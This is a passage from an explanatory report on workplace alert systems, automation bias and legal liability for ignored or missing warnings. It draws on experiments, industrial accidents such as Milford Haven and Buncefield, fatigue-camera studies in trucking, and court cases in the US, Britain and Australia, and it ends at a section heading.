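Each shift has 10,000 encounters, of which 10 are dangerous (*p* = 0.001). If the system detects 95% of the dangerous encounters (*h* = 0.95) and gives false alerts in 2% of the safe ones (*f* = 0.02), drivers get an average of 9.5 real alerts and about 200 false ones per shift, so about 1 alert in 22 is real. An alert goes off somewhere in the building roughly every two minutes.

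Most alerts are false because danger is rare. With 999 harmless encounters for every dangerous one, even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more false alerts than real ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that this often happens even with very sensitive detectors set to very strict thresholds.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would leave about 20 false alerts per shift, and about 1 alert in 3 would be real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of real alerts only from 1 in 22 to 1 in 21.

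Overall accuracy is almost useless here. The warehouse system classifies 98% of encounters correctly, but a system that never gave an alert would be correct 99.9% of the time.

### What people do when most alarms are false

Most people answer some alarms but not all, even when the danger is serious or the system is usually wrong. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of subjects responded about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. If they expected half the alarms to be real, for example, they answered about half. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

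Matching is a poor strategy when responding to a false alarm does little harm and ignoring a real one could kill someone. If braking for an alert takes a driver ten seconds, answering all 209 alerts would take about 35 minutes of driving time per shift across the whole warehouse. That seems a small loss for stopping at nine or ten real dangers, but drivers can only answer every alert if their targets allow for the lost time.

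The table applies the matching pattern to the warehouse, on the assumption that drivers can't tell real alerts from false ones and so respond to the same share of each.

| Setting | Real alerts per shift | False alerts per shift | Share of alerts that are real | Real alerts answered per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 9.5 | 200 | 1 in 22 | 0.4 |
| 100% detection, 2% false alarms | 10 | 200 | 1 in 21 | 0.5 |
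| 95% detection, 0.2% false alarms | 9.5 | 20 | 1 in 3 | 3.1 |
| 80% detection, 0.2% false alarms | 8 | 20 | 1 in 3.5 | 2.3 |

The assumption is too pessimistic, because a driver who glances around will often see whether somebody is there. Drivers in a real aisle also have more at stake than people in a laboratory. So the last column is more useful for comparing the settings than for predicting what would happen in any warehouse.

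The system in the last row detects fewer dangers than the one in the first row, but drivers answer more than five times as many of its real alerts. An employer might reasonably decide to make its cameras less sensitive, but they would then miss two dangerous encounters per shift instead of one every two shifts. These misses matter more if drivers have come to assume that no alert means the aisle is clear.

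### Treating silence as an all-clear

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes the method in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map.

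Half of the participants also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. Of the 100 events in the trials, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports these averages as 41%, 3% and about 65%. Only one student in the aided group followed none of the wrong instructions, while nearly a quarter followed all six.

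The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overconfidence doesn't explain why they relied on it. Perhaps they did so because checking four gauges while steering is hard work and the aid gave them a way to avoid it.

But the aided group did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68 for the other group. Skitka's figures make it possible to see where the difference came from:

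- On the 88 events where the aid was right, the aided students gave 83.0 correct responses and the unaided ones 71.9.
- On the 12 where it was silent or wrong, the aided students gave 5.6 correct responses and the unaided ones 11.8.

So a correct prompt raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, while a wrong or missing prompt lowered it by about 52. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. This is a rough extrapolation from a single experiment, and people would probably rely less on an aid that failed that often.

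It also counts all events equally, but in a warehouse one missed pedestrian could outweigh many avoided near misses. Before the warehouse installed cameras, a careful driver would slow down and look at every blind corner. If the driver now looks only when the buzzer sounds, the cameras have to catch nearly everything the driver used to catch.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and found that people with an aid that was right less than about 70% of the time did worse than people with no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and adds that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

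The threshold isn't firm. In another experiment, people monitored a process with an alarm system that sometimes missed events. Even those whose system was only 68.75% reliable did better at the monitoring than people with no alarms. However, they had to put in more effort, and they did relatively worse at a second task they were doing at the same time. This matters for forklift drivers, who always have another task besides monitoring for hazards.

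The 70% threshold also doesn't carry over easily to a warehouse. Experimenters usually make events common enough to study in an hour or so, and real dangers are much rarer. The cameras in the example are 98% accurate, far above the threshold, but 21 of every 22 alerts are false. An employer who bought them after reading that aids are useful above 70% reliability would have misunderstood the finding.

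### Whether experience and training help

In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also found that complacency about automation appears mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

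Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the crew-alerting display showed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

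Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An operator interviewed in an accident investigation may therefore honestly report a check that never happened.

The same study tested whether accountability makes people more careful. Imposing accountability demands on some pilots made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The second result came from a post hoc analysis, so it may only mean that careful people feel accountable. If so, an employer can't make someone a good overseer just by naming them as responsible.

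Skitka's students had a plain warning that the aid could be wrong, and most of them still followed it. This casts doubt on the part of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act that relies on overseers being aware of automation bias.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Alerts can also fail when nearly all of them are true. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and the storm disrupted several other units. Staff shut most of them down but kept one, the catalytic cracker, running. About five hours later there was an explosion.

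According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system indicated that the valve was open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, which was not designed to take it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which ignited about 110 metres away.

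In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, which injured 26 people, the two operators had 275 alarms to deal with, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the regulator's full investigation. At that rate, a person can silence alarms but has no time to think about them. The screens also didn't give the operators an overview of the process, which might have helped them make sense of the alarms.

The operators at Milford Haven could have trusted their alarms and still missed the useful ones, whereas the warehouse drivers learn over weeks that their buzzer is usually wrong. A disturbance in one part of a plant pushes readings past their limits in many others, so a single fault can set off dozens of accurate alarms, which make the useful ones hard to find. The formula for the share of real alerts would have given a high figure that afternoon, but it wouldn't have helped anyone. An employer therefore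 has to know how many alerts arrive in the worst ten minutes as well as how many are false in an average week.

HSE also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance, but the valve would still have been closed.

### Fatigue alarms in trucks

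The best evidence that alerts are worth installing comes from truck drivers. Researchers at Monash University analysed data from a large Australian haulage company that had fitted cameras to its cabs. The data covered 342 trucks and almost 80 million kilometres of driving from 2011 onwards.

The camera tracked the driver's eyelids and head, and an event counted as fatigue if the driver's eyes were closed for at least 1.5 seconds. In the baseline phase, the average event lasted 2.5 seconds, during which the truck travelled about 37 metres.

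The company used the system in three phases. In the first, it recorded events without alerting anyone. In the second, it warned drivers with a voice or tone and a vibrating seat. In the third, a trained observer at the camera supplier's operations centre also watched a three-second clip of each event and, if it showed fatigue, notified the company's dispatchers. They could then speak to the driver and recommend a break or send a replacement.

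| Phase | Trips with a fatigue event | Change in the rate of events, adjusted for hours driven |
|---|---|---|
| Silent recording | 3.74% | – |
| Alarm in the cab | 1.3% | 66% lower than in the silent phase |
| Alarm plus follow-up by the company | 0.18% | 94% lower than in the silent phase |

The follow-up removed about five-sixths of the events that remained after the alarm alone. One likely reason is that the observer filtered out false alarms. Drivers heard an alarm for every detection, including those the observer later rejected, but dispatchers heard only about confirmed events and so had good reason to take each one seriously. A driver who knows that a dispatcher will call also has a reason to stop before the second alarm or sleep properly before the next trip.

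The study has real weaknesses. Its phases came one after another, so other changes at the company could account for some of the improvement. The company also already had an unusually strong safety programme. The study measured closed eyes and had no data on crashes, who was driving on each trip, or what the dispatchers did. The camera's maker, Seeing Machines, funded the work and employed one of the researchers, and its staff decided which events counted. A separate analysis of the 16 trucks in all three phases gave similar results, which at least rules out a change in the mix of trucks as the explanation.

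A newer randomised trial addresses some of these problems. The Australian motoring organisation NRMA's account of it, *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), reports that alarms from Seeing Machines' Guardian system were associated with 55% fewer fatigue events in fleet drivers. Hard braking fell by 48% and hard cornering by 34%. Alarms from a rival system, Optalert, cut critical drowsiness events by more than half, and drivers using it chose to nap more often. Australian motoring clubs paid for the research, according to the Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles*, so the main finding no longer depends on a manufacturer-funded study.

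Turning on the cars' own lane-departure warnings, however, made no difference to drowsiness or hazardous driving. In a companion study on a test track, a driver-monitoring system built into Subaru cars detected only about 10% of severe impairment and had a false-alarm rate of 33%. By contrast, a near-crash was 27 times more likely in the five minutes after a Guardian alarm. People seem to respond well to alarms that are usually right, as Bliss and colleagues' experiment would predict.

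However, AutoVision News, a trade publication, reports a University of Iowa study in which notifications changed neither how often drivers took breaks nor when they took them. Money may be part of the reason tired people keep driving, since an alarm doesn't replace the pay they lose by stopping. In *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, a 2025 interview study, all 44 participants from the transport industry agreed that fatigue was an issue, and many talked about financial losses as well as crashes.

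Freight News' *Driver fatigue demands multifaceted approach* describes a study that a South African supply-chain analyst began after hauliers complained that their in-cab monitors were disappointing. The study concluded that the monitors needed to be combined with proper scheduling, education and behaviour change. Many companies have already accepted part of this argument. Australia's heavy vehicle regulator, the NHVR, says most of the systems available there send information to the company as well as the driver.

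### How far the truck results apply elsewhere

A fatigue alarm is unusually easy to respond to. The driver can compare it with how they feel, and usually has a few minutes to find a place to stop. Alarms are also rare, since even in the silent phase fewer than 4% of trips had a fatigue event. By contrast, a forklift driver has only seconds to respond to a pedestrian alert, and the system may already have given 20 false alarms that morning.

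The benefit of company follow-up probably transfers to warehouses better than the benefit of the alarm. A warehouse supervisor could review clips of flagged encounters, discard the false ones and look into the rest. The review would come too late to affect those encounters, but it could show that most of the real ones happen at the same corner, where the employer could then put a barrier. At 30 seconds a clip, reviewing 209 alerts would take about an hour and three-quarters for every shift.

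AI recommendations raise a slightly different problem, because the person has time to think. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI, but people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

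This broadly fits the older findings. It suggests that a manager who knows the site can improve an AI-drafted risk assessment, while one who doesn't is more likely to accept its mistakes or change parts that were right. The experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since. Better models make fewer errors, but each error now follows a longer run of good advice, and earlier research found that people check least after such a run.

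### A trial that could settle the question

Studies in simulators and trucks can't show on their own how warehouse drivers will respond to alerts after six months. A field trial in warehouses could, and most of the equipment is already in place. *The impact of heart rate-based drowsiness monitoring on adverse driving events* (Wolkow, Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2020) reports a small workplace trial in Malaysia that compared 25 truck drivers who wore a drowsiness detector with 34 in a control group. A warehouse version would need more sites and random assignment, which that trial lacked.

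Suppose that 40 similar warehouses took part. All of them would first run their cameras silently for a month, to measure how often dangerous encounters happen without alerts. The researchers would then randomly assign ten warehouses to each of these arrangements for six months:

- the cameras stay silent
- drivers get alerts at the supplier's usual setting
- drivers get alerts at a setting with far fewer false alarms, even if it misses more dangers
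- drivers get the same alerts as in the third group, and a supervisor follows up every confirmed danger.

The main outcome would be the number of dangerous encounters, because injuries would be too rare to compare. Reviewers would judge the footage without knowing which group it came from, and would also measure whether drivers braked in time. Six months should be long enough for the novelty to wear off and for drivers to learn how often the buzzer is wrong.

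The most informative cases would be the dangers that the cameras missed, which an independent system, such as radio tags on people and trucks, would have to find. If drivers who normally received alerts braked less often in those cases than drivers who never received them, the alerts would be making drivers less watchful, as the aid did to Skitka's students. If the cameras in each warehouse missed one danger every two shifts, ten warehouses running two shifts a day would produce about 1,800 cases in six months, enough to detect a fairly small difference.

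The silent group raises an ethical problem, because its cameras would record dangers without warning anyone. Every site would need reasonable physical protections in place before the trial began, and an independent monitor would need the power to end the silent phase early if the footage showed people were at serious risk. Suppliers could provide the cameras, but someone else should pay for the trial and count the results.

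## Who is held responsible when an alert is ignored

Many alert systems record the time and place of every alert, often with a short video. After an accident, investigators can use these records to work out who knew about the danger, for how long, and what they did about it. Suppose a forklift hits a pedestrian at a corner of the example warehouse where the cameras gave 300 alerts in the previous month. If 1 alert in 22 is real, about 14 of them were for dangerous encounters. These alerts make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an accident there, though they don't prove that the employer broke the law.

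### What the employer knew

In Britain and Australia, courts mainly ask whether the employer did what was reasonably practicable, which depends partly on what it knew about the danger. In the United States, the government has to prove the employer's knowledge separately. In *Angel Brothers Enterprises, Limited versus Martin Walsh*, a federal appeals court opinion, Judge Costa (2021) writes that when the government accuses an employer of breaking a safety standard, it must show that the standard applied, that the employer failed to comply with it, that workers had access or exposure to the danger, and that the employer knew about the conditions or could have found out through reasonable diligence.

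An employer has *actual knowledge* if, for example, a supervisor watches a clip of a driver speeding through a crossing. It has *constructive knowledge* if nobody knew about the speeding but reasonable diligence would have revealed it, for example because a supervisor was supposed to review the clips and never did. Either kind of knowledge is enough to establish a violation.

A *willful* violation is more serious and carries a maximum fine about ten times as high. It requires intentional disregard of the legal requirements or plain indifference to them. A manager who watches the clips, knows that a safety standard requires a barrier and decides to do without one would probably be committing a willful violation.

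### How a supervisor's knowledge becomes the company's

Angel Brothers, a construction company, was laying a drainage pipe beside a road in Texas. Its safety manager told the foreman, Salvador Vidal, that the next stretch needed a trench box, whose walls protect workers from a cave-in. The next day, Vidal let a crew member, Salvador Fonseca, work in the trench without one. Vidal thought this would be fine because the job would take only 10 to 15 minutes, and installing the box would have taken longer and blocked an intersection. An OSHA inspector happened to visit while Fonseca was in the trench.

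The company challenged the resulting $35,000 penalty, arguing that what Vidal knew should not count against it. The court disagreed because a company can act only through people. If a company gives a supervisor the job of enforcing safety rules, the supervisor's knowledge of workers' violations counts as the company's knowledge.

The Fifth Circuit makes an exception when the supervisor's own conduct is the violation. In that case, it attributes the supervisor's knowledge to the company only if the misconduct was foreseeable. Otherwise, the supervisor's awareness of his own violation would be enough to establish that the company knew. The court held that the exception does not cover a foreman who sends someone else into danger, a question that OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, had found unclear. Some other federal appeals courts reject the exception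 altogether.

A warehouse supervisor who sees alerts about speeding drivers and lets the drivers keep speeding is in much the same position as Vidal. If the supervisor ignores a buzzer while driving a forklift, the exception might apply, at least in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the states this court covers.

The court also upheld the finding that the violation was willful, because the safety manager had told Vidal about the trench box only a day earlier. An alert could help show willfulness, as that instruction did, if it warned a particular supervisor of a particular danger. However, Vidal had no reason to doubt the safety manager, whereas a supervisor who has seen 200 false alarms that day may honestly think the next one is false too. That belief would count against a finding of willfulness, but the employer would then have to explain why it kept using a system that gave so many false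 alarms.

### Alerts that nobody opened

*Angel Brothers* doesn't settle whether an unopened alert counts as knowledge, because Vidal was standing beside the trench. An unread email is hard to describe as actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge is more likely, since the rule the court applied covers facts an employee has "reason to know", and someone whose job is to read alerts has reason to know what is in them.

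The employer could reply that reasonable diligence has limits, and that nobody could carefully review every alert from a system that gives 209 per shift. A court would probably consider how serious the alerts were, whether anyone had the job of reading them, and how long they had gone unread. Failing to act on an alert that arrived two minutes before the accident is much easier to excuse than failing to act on one that arrived every morning for weeks. This is only an inference from the general test, and a court could decide otherwise.

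A prosecution in Western Australia involved a situation close to this one. In February 2017, Centurion Transport, a Perth haulage company, began fitting its own and its contractors' trucks with Guardian, the fatigue-detection system in the NRMA trial. The state government's *Prosecution Details*, the official record of the case, describes a set-up much like the one in the Monash truck study. The system alerted the driver at once, and Centurion got a message within minutes if reviewers confirmed a fatigue event. Centurion hired an extra person for a new night shift so that someone could respond at any hour.

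If the camera couldn't see the driver's face for ten minutes, the system logged a "field of view exception", but under the supplier's recommended settings it didn't sound an alarm in the cab or send Centurion a live message. The exceptions appeared only in a daily report, which arrived by email at 6 am and covered the previous 24 hours.

On 2 September 2017, a driver deliberately moved the camera in a truck so that it no longer worked properly. Over the next eight weeks, the system logged 468 exceptions in that truck, about eight or nine a day, and 465 of them were for a misaligned camera. The record is unclear on whether anyone opened the reports that listed them, but Centurion took no action. The same driver was at the wheel on the night of 26 October when the truck left the road, overturned and caught fire. A second driver, who was asleep in the bunk behind the seats, died.

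A court convicted the driver of dangerous driving causing death and imposed a sentence of three years and four months. Prosecutors argued that the driver had fallen asleep, but the judge made no specific finding on this. In a separate case, prosecutors charged the company Centurion with failing to provide a contractor's workers, so far as was practicable, with a working environment that didn't expose them to hazards. They did not allege that Centurion had caused or contributed to the death. Centurion pleaded guilty in August 2022, and in December a magistrate fined it A$40,000 and ordered it to pay about A$19,000 in costs.

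Centurion's liability had two bases:

- It had not monitored the daily reports adequately. It might have noticed the pattern if the same employee had read them every day, if someone had compared each one with the previous week's, or if it had put the data into a database.
- It had not set the system to alert the driver or the company when the camera lost sight of the driver's face, although doing so would have meant departing from the supplier's recommended settings.

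So an employer can't assume that the default settings satisfy its duty. The case also concerned messages about the system itself. These messages matter for safety, though they are easy to treat as maintenance. A fatigue camera that points the wrong way gives no fatigue alerts, and a manager who reads only those alerts may think the driver is doing well.

The case against Centurion shows that an employer can commit an offence by leaving reports unexamined, even if prosecutors don't try to prove that the failure caused an injury. It doesn't answer the American question about knowledge. Centurion pleaded guilty, so the magistrate didn't have to decide a contested argument, and the charge depended on what was practicable.

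### Warnings that reached the managers

In a British case, managers received many warnings but acted on few of them. On 3 October 2015, Kailash Chander, a 77-year-old bus driver, mistook the accelerator for the brake in Coventry city centre. The bus crashed into a supermarket, killing a seven-year-old passenger and a 76-year-old pedestrian.

According to *Bus Operator fined £2.3 million following fatal crash*, an account from the prosecuting barrister's chambers, Lincoln House, Chander had worked an average of 72 hours a week in the previous four weeks. His employer, Midland Red (South), had received passenger complaints and a warning that fatigue was affecting his driving. One manager had suggested that the company consider no longer using him as a driver.

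The company also had telematics, equipment that records how a vehicle moves and sends the data to its operator. *£2.3m fine but will it really make any difference?*, a road-safety consultant's column in Logistics Matters, reports that the system had triggered eight warning letters to Chander for harsh braking, acceleration and speeding. The column also says the company let him miss a meeting about his driving because it needed him on the road.

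Midland Red admitted breaching sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act. Judge Paul Farrer found the company's culpability high, although it generally had a responsible attitude to safety and the serious failings were at the depot. He reduced the fine from £3.5 million to about £2.3 million, taking off a third for the early guilty plea. Chander was unfit to stand trial because of dementia, but a jury found that he had driven dangerously, and the court put him under supervision for two years.

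The judge's criticism, as reported in Oxford Times' *Bus company fined £2.3 million for failings over fatal crash*, concerns a warning to limit Chander's hours, which depot managers "almost immediately ignored". Neither that report nor the chambers' account mentions telematics, so it would be a mistake to treat this as a fine for ignoring telematics. The letters probably added to a case that was already strong, since the company had also warned Chander after four crashes in three years.

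Sivakumar's *Bus company fined £2.3 million after unfit driver killed two people* quotes a telematics supplier who says the crash might not have happened if the company had acted on the telematics warnings. The supplier may be right but has an interest in saying so, and the managers had also failed to act on warnings from people. A letter telling a tired driver to brake more gently does little good if the depot keeps giving him 70-hour weeks. SHP's *£2.3m fine for Stagecoach group company in bus crash case* (2018) reports that the company's later changes included stronger controls on working hours and more medical testing.

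### When an individual manager answers

A company can be liable because of what a supervisor knew, even if the supervisor is not. The Connect Logistics prosecutions in Australia show when managers may be held personally responsible. The warnings in that case came from timesheets and a contractor's complaints, but a court could treat stored alerts in much the same way.

On 22 April 2020, a Connect Logistics truck driver who was short of sleep and high on methamphetamine hit and killed four police officers on a Melbourne freeway. NHVR's *Case learnings* (2023), a summary by Australia's heavy vehicle regulator, reports that investigators examined seven months of the company's records and found fatigue breaches in more than 800 of about 1,900 shifts. The supervisor had checked and endorsed over 500 of those shifts. The company's main contractor had formally reported repeated breaches, and senior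 managers had approved timesheets falsified under other employees' names.

| Who | Penalty | What counted for or against them |
|---|---|---|
| The company | A$2.31 million fine and a 12-month ban on transport activities | It was reckless, and had identified only 22 of the breaches |
| The managing director | A$22,500 fine and an order to undertake training | He knew there was a problem but accepted someone's word and did nothing more |
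| The national operations manager | Three years in prison, with parole possible after 12 months; later bailed pending appeal | He was reckless about the risk, and the magistrate called his conduct "deliberate and deceitful" |
| The driver's immediate supervisor | Three-year community corrections order | He should have known of the risks, but the driver's unfitness was not necessarily obvious to him |

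The operations manager, Cris Large, received the heaviest sentence of the three managers, although he was further from the driver than the supervisor was. Holding Redlich's *Landmark CoR prosecutions* (2024), a law firm's account, explains that Australian heavy vehicle law places a personal duty on the "operator", the person or business that controls or directs the use of a vehicle. Large was the first employee convicted as an operator. Before this case, lawyers had assumed the term covered only businesses and owner-drivers.

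It is less clear how much Large personally approved. Hamilton Locke, another law firm, says that he endorsed hundreds of the offending shifts, whereas the regulator attributes the endorsements to "the supervisor". AutoExec's *Twist for trucking boss jailed over deadly Eastern Freeway crash* (2024) reports that Large got bail a day after he was sentenced and appealed against both the conviction and the sentence. The result of that appeal is worth checking before relying on the case.

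The immediate supervisor, Simiona Tuteru, was more directly involved. After a sleepless night, the driver came to Tuteru, who was also a pastor, and asked him to lift a witch's curse. According to Pakenham Officer Star News' *Eastern Fwy trucking boss walks free on community order* (2024), Tuteru said a prayer and then asked the driver to take out a load. Tuteru first faced manslaughter charges, but OHS Reps' *Supervisor sentenced over fatal truck incident* reports that the court considered the facts could not have supported them.

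AAP's *Trucking firm fined $2m following four police deaths* reports that the court heard the firm's managing director, Corey Matthews, thought the safety breaches had been resolved. The magistrate was unimpressed because Matthews had relied on someone who was part of the problem. A director checking for unanswered alerts should therefore look at the log, or have someone independent look at it, instead of just asking the manager who was supposed to answer them.

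An individual manager's liability seems to depend mainly on whether they controlled the dangerous work, were aware of the risk and decided to go ahead anyway. A manager who reads fatigue alerts, could take the driver off the road and repeatedly does nothing is therefore at real risk of prosecution under this law. Someone who receives the same alerts but can only forward them is at less risk. Outside heavy vehicle transport, a court would apply different rules, such as the due diligence duty that Australian safety law places on company officers.

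### When the worker gets the blame

Courts are most likely to punish workers whose own conduct was dangerous, such as the driver who moved the Guardian camera. They tend to be more lenient when the worker followed the employer's usual practice. NHVR's *Primary Duty Matters*, a table of sentences under the heavy vehicle law, lists the case of a supervisor in Victoria who let a job applicant drive a truck at 4 am during an overnight interview. The applicant, who later tested positive for methamphetamine, rolled the truck and killed many chickens. The court fined the supervisor A$6,500 and the company A$35,000. It considered the company more culpable because the company had operated since the 1970s without the necessary procedures and had previously let another applicant drive.

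In the United States, OSHA can fine employers but not their workers. However, an employer can avoid liability by proving that the violation resulted from unpreventable employee misconduct. As Costa explains, it has to show four things, which could apply to alerts as follows:

| What the employer must prove | What this could mean for forklift alerts |
|---|---|
| It had rules designed to prevent the violation | Drivers must stop when the buzzer sounds |
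| It communicated the rules adequately | Every driver received training on the rule, in a language they understand |
| It took steps to discover violations | A supervisor reviews the alert log and some of the footage |
| It enforced the rules effectively when it discovered violations | Managers deal with drivers who don't stop |

An alert log helps with the third requirement but can make the fourth harder to meet. If the log shows that drivers ignored 190 alerts a shift for six months and nobody said anything, the employer will struggle to show that it enforced its rule.

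Angel Brothers failed on the fourth requirement. It carried out more than a thousand excavations a year but could document disciplining employees for breaking the rules only twice, both times after OSHA had found the violation. OSHA had found four trenching violations in only five inspections over five years, and the court thought it implausible that the company broke the rules almost only when inspectors were watching. The company's own safety manager said that he frequently found irregularities.

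Judge Edith Jones dissented, calling the finding against the company "close to a deranged call". She thought it made little sense to fault the company for not disciplining Fonseca, since he probably felt he had to obey his foreman. This is a good point, and it exposes a problem with the defence. An employer that wants to keep the defence available has a reason to punish workers and document it, even when a supervisor or an unrealistic target caused the violation. *Importance of Supervisor Training and Employee Discipline in Contesting OSHA Citations* (Deffebach and Kapoor, 2021), a law firm's note on the case, reminds employers to discipline workers who break safety rules.

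Disciplining someone after an accident may not prove that an employer enforced its rules effectively. Keller and Heckman (2024) describe a Fifth Circuit case, involving a company called Abrams, in which the court agreed that it did not. OSHA had argued that a violation lasting six hours was strong evidence of lax enforcement. With stored alerts, the government could often establish to the minute how long a violation lasted.

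The defence also assumes that workers could reasonably have followed the rule. Most people start to ignore some alerts when nearly all of them are false, so if a rule requires drivers to stop at every alert, they will constantly break it unless the employer reduces the false alarms or allows time for the stops. If almost every driver breaks the rule, the employer will struggle to persuade a court that one driver's failure was unpreventable misconduct.

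### Whether stored alerts discourage monitoring

Employers can object that this treatment of alerts penalises them for monitoring. Centurion invested more than A$2.5 million in Guardian and paid for its installation in contractors' trucks. A rival without cameras could not have faced the same charge, because it would have had no exceptions to overlook. Lawyers might therefore advise employers to buy alarms that warn the driver but keep no records.

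Once the records exist, an employer usually can't keep them out of a case. OSHA can subpoena documents, and each side in a lawsuit can generally require the other to hand over relevant material. If a party to a US federal lawsuit destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it. The supplier may also have a copy. In the Centurion case, the fire destroyed the recordings in the truck, but the supplier's records showed that the driver had moved the camera.

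Jury awards can be much larger than a regulator's fine. CCJ's *C.H. Robinson warns of 'soaring' transportation costs if record nuclear verdict stands* describes a July 2026 verdict in which a Dallas jury awarded $604 million to the families of three people killed in a truck crash. The jury found that C.H. Robinson, a freight broker, had negligently hired a carrier with known safety alerts. The company disputes the verdict and plans to appeal if it becomes final. Injured American workers usually can't sue their own employer for negligence, but they could try to use alert records in a lawsuit against another company on the site.

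The objection has some force, but employers who avoid keeping records also take a risk. Connect Logistics received a then-record fine under the heavy vehicle law based on timesheets and complaints. In a Queensland case in the regulator's table, a company's staff had altered at least 31 of the 40 weekly worksheets that drivers submitted. The alterations confirmed that the company knew about the fatigue breaches, and the court fined it A$1.2 million. The law also treats employers as knowing what a diligent employer would have found out (constructive knowledge), so choosing not to find out is a weak defence.

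An employer can also break the law by failing to adopt a reasonably practicable precaution, which may include a camera that keeps a log. Wanting to avoid creating evidence would not excuse the failure.

Records can also protect an employer that acts on them. If the warehouse's log shows that a supervisor reviewed the flagged encounters every week, moved the racking that blocked the drivers' view and spoke to the two drivers who kept speeding, the log is probably the best evidence the employer could have in its defense.

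The objection is most convincing for technology so new that nobody yet expects employers to use it. An employer that tries it voluntarily may discover hundreds of problems in the first week and be unable to fix them all immediately, while one that waits faces little legal risk. The law could reduce this disincentive by giving employers reasonable time to address the problems a new system detects, as long as they start with the most serious dangers. OSHA took a similar approach to voluntary safety audits in 2000, when it adopted a policy of not routinely asking for the audits at the start of an inspection, or using them as evidence of willfulness against an employer that had responded in good faith. A continuous stream of alerts may not count as an audit under that policy, but OSHA could extend the same protection to it.

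## Who is held responsible when the system gives no warning or wrong advice

A system may give no alert because it missed the hazard or because somebody switched it off. It may also give bad advice that someone then follows. The employer owes its workers the same duty in each case, but the mistake may be a supplier's, a contractor's or a manager's, and several of them may be held responsible.

### How a fuel tank overflowed without an alarm

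Two safety devices failed on the same tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005. *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority, Britain's safety and environment regulators, describes both devices. Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres of petrol. A gauge displayed the level in the control room, with alarms at three heights. Above these, an independent switch was supposed to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

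| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:50, Saturday | A delivery of petrol into the tank began |
| 03:05, Sunday | The gauge stuck, and the screen went on showing the same level |
| 05:37 | Petrol began to spill from vents in the tank's roof |
| 06:01 | Somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump; a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion |

The three alarms depended on the gauge, so none could sound. The supervisors were "working to alarms", relying on an alarm to tell them when a tank was getting full. For two and a half hours the screen showed a constant level in a tank that was filling, but the supervisors could fully view only one tank at a time, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. More than 250,000 litres escaped. The explosion injured 43 people, according to BBC News' *Firms ordered to pay almost £10m over Buncefield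 blast*, and the judge called it "little short of miraculous" that nobody died.

The supervisors had good reason to distrust the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August. They sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, but nobody established why it kept sticking. Staff didn't log every failure, so the operations manager didn't know how often it happened. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch, and the supervisors had brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full.

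They relied on the alarms because they had little other information. They couldn't see the flow rate in two of the three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline filling Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week.

The gauge software might have detected the problem. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that operators could enter which way a level should be moving and get an alarm if the reading did not match, but that this function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912. The Competent Authority says only that later versions of the software could do this.

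### Why the high-level switch did not work

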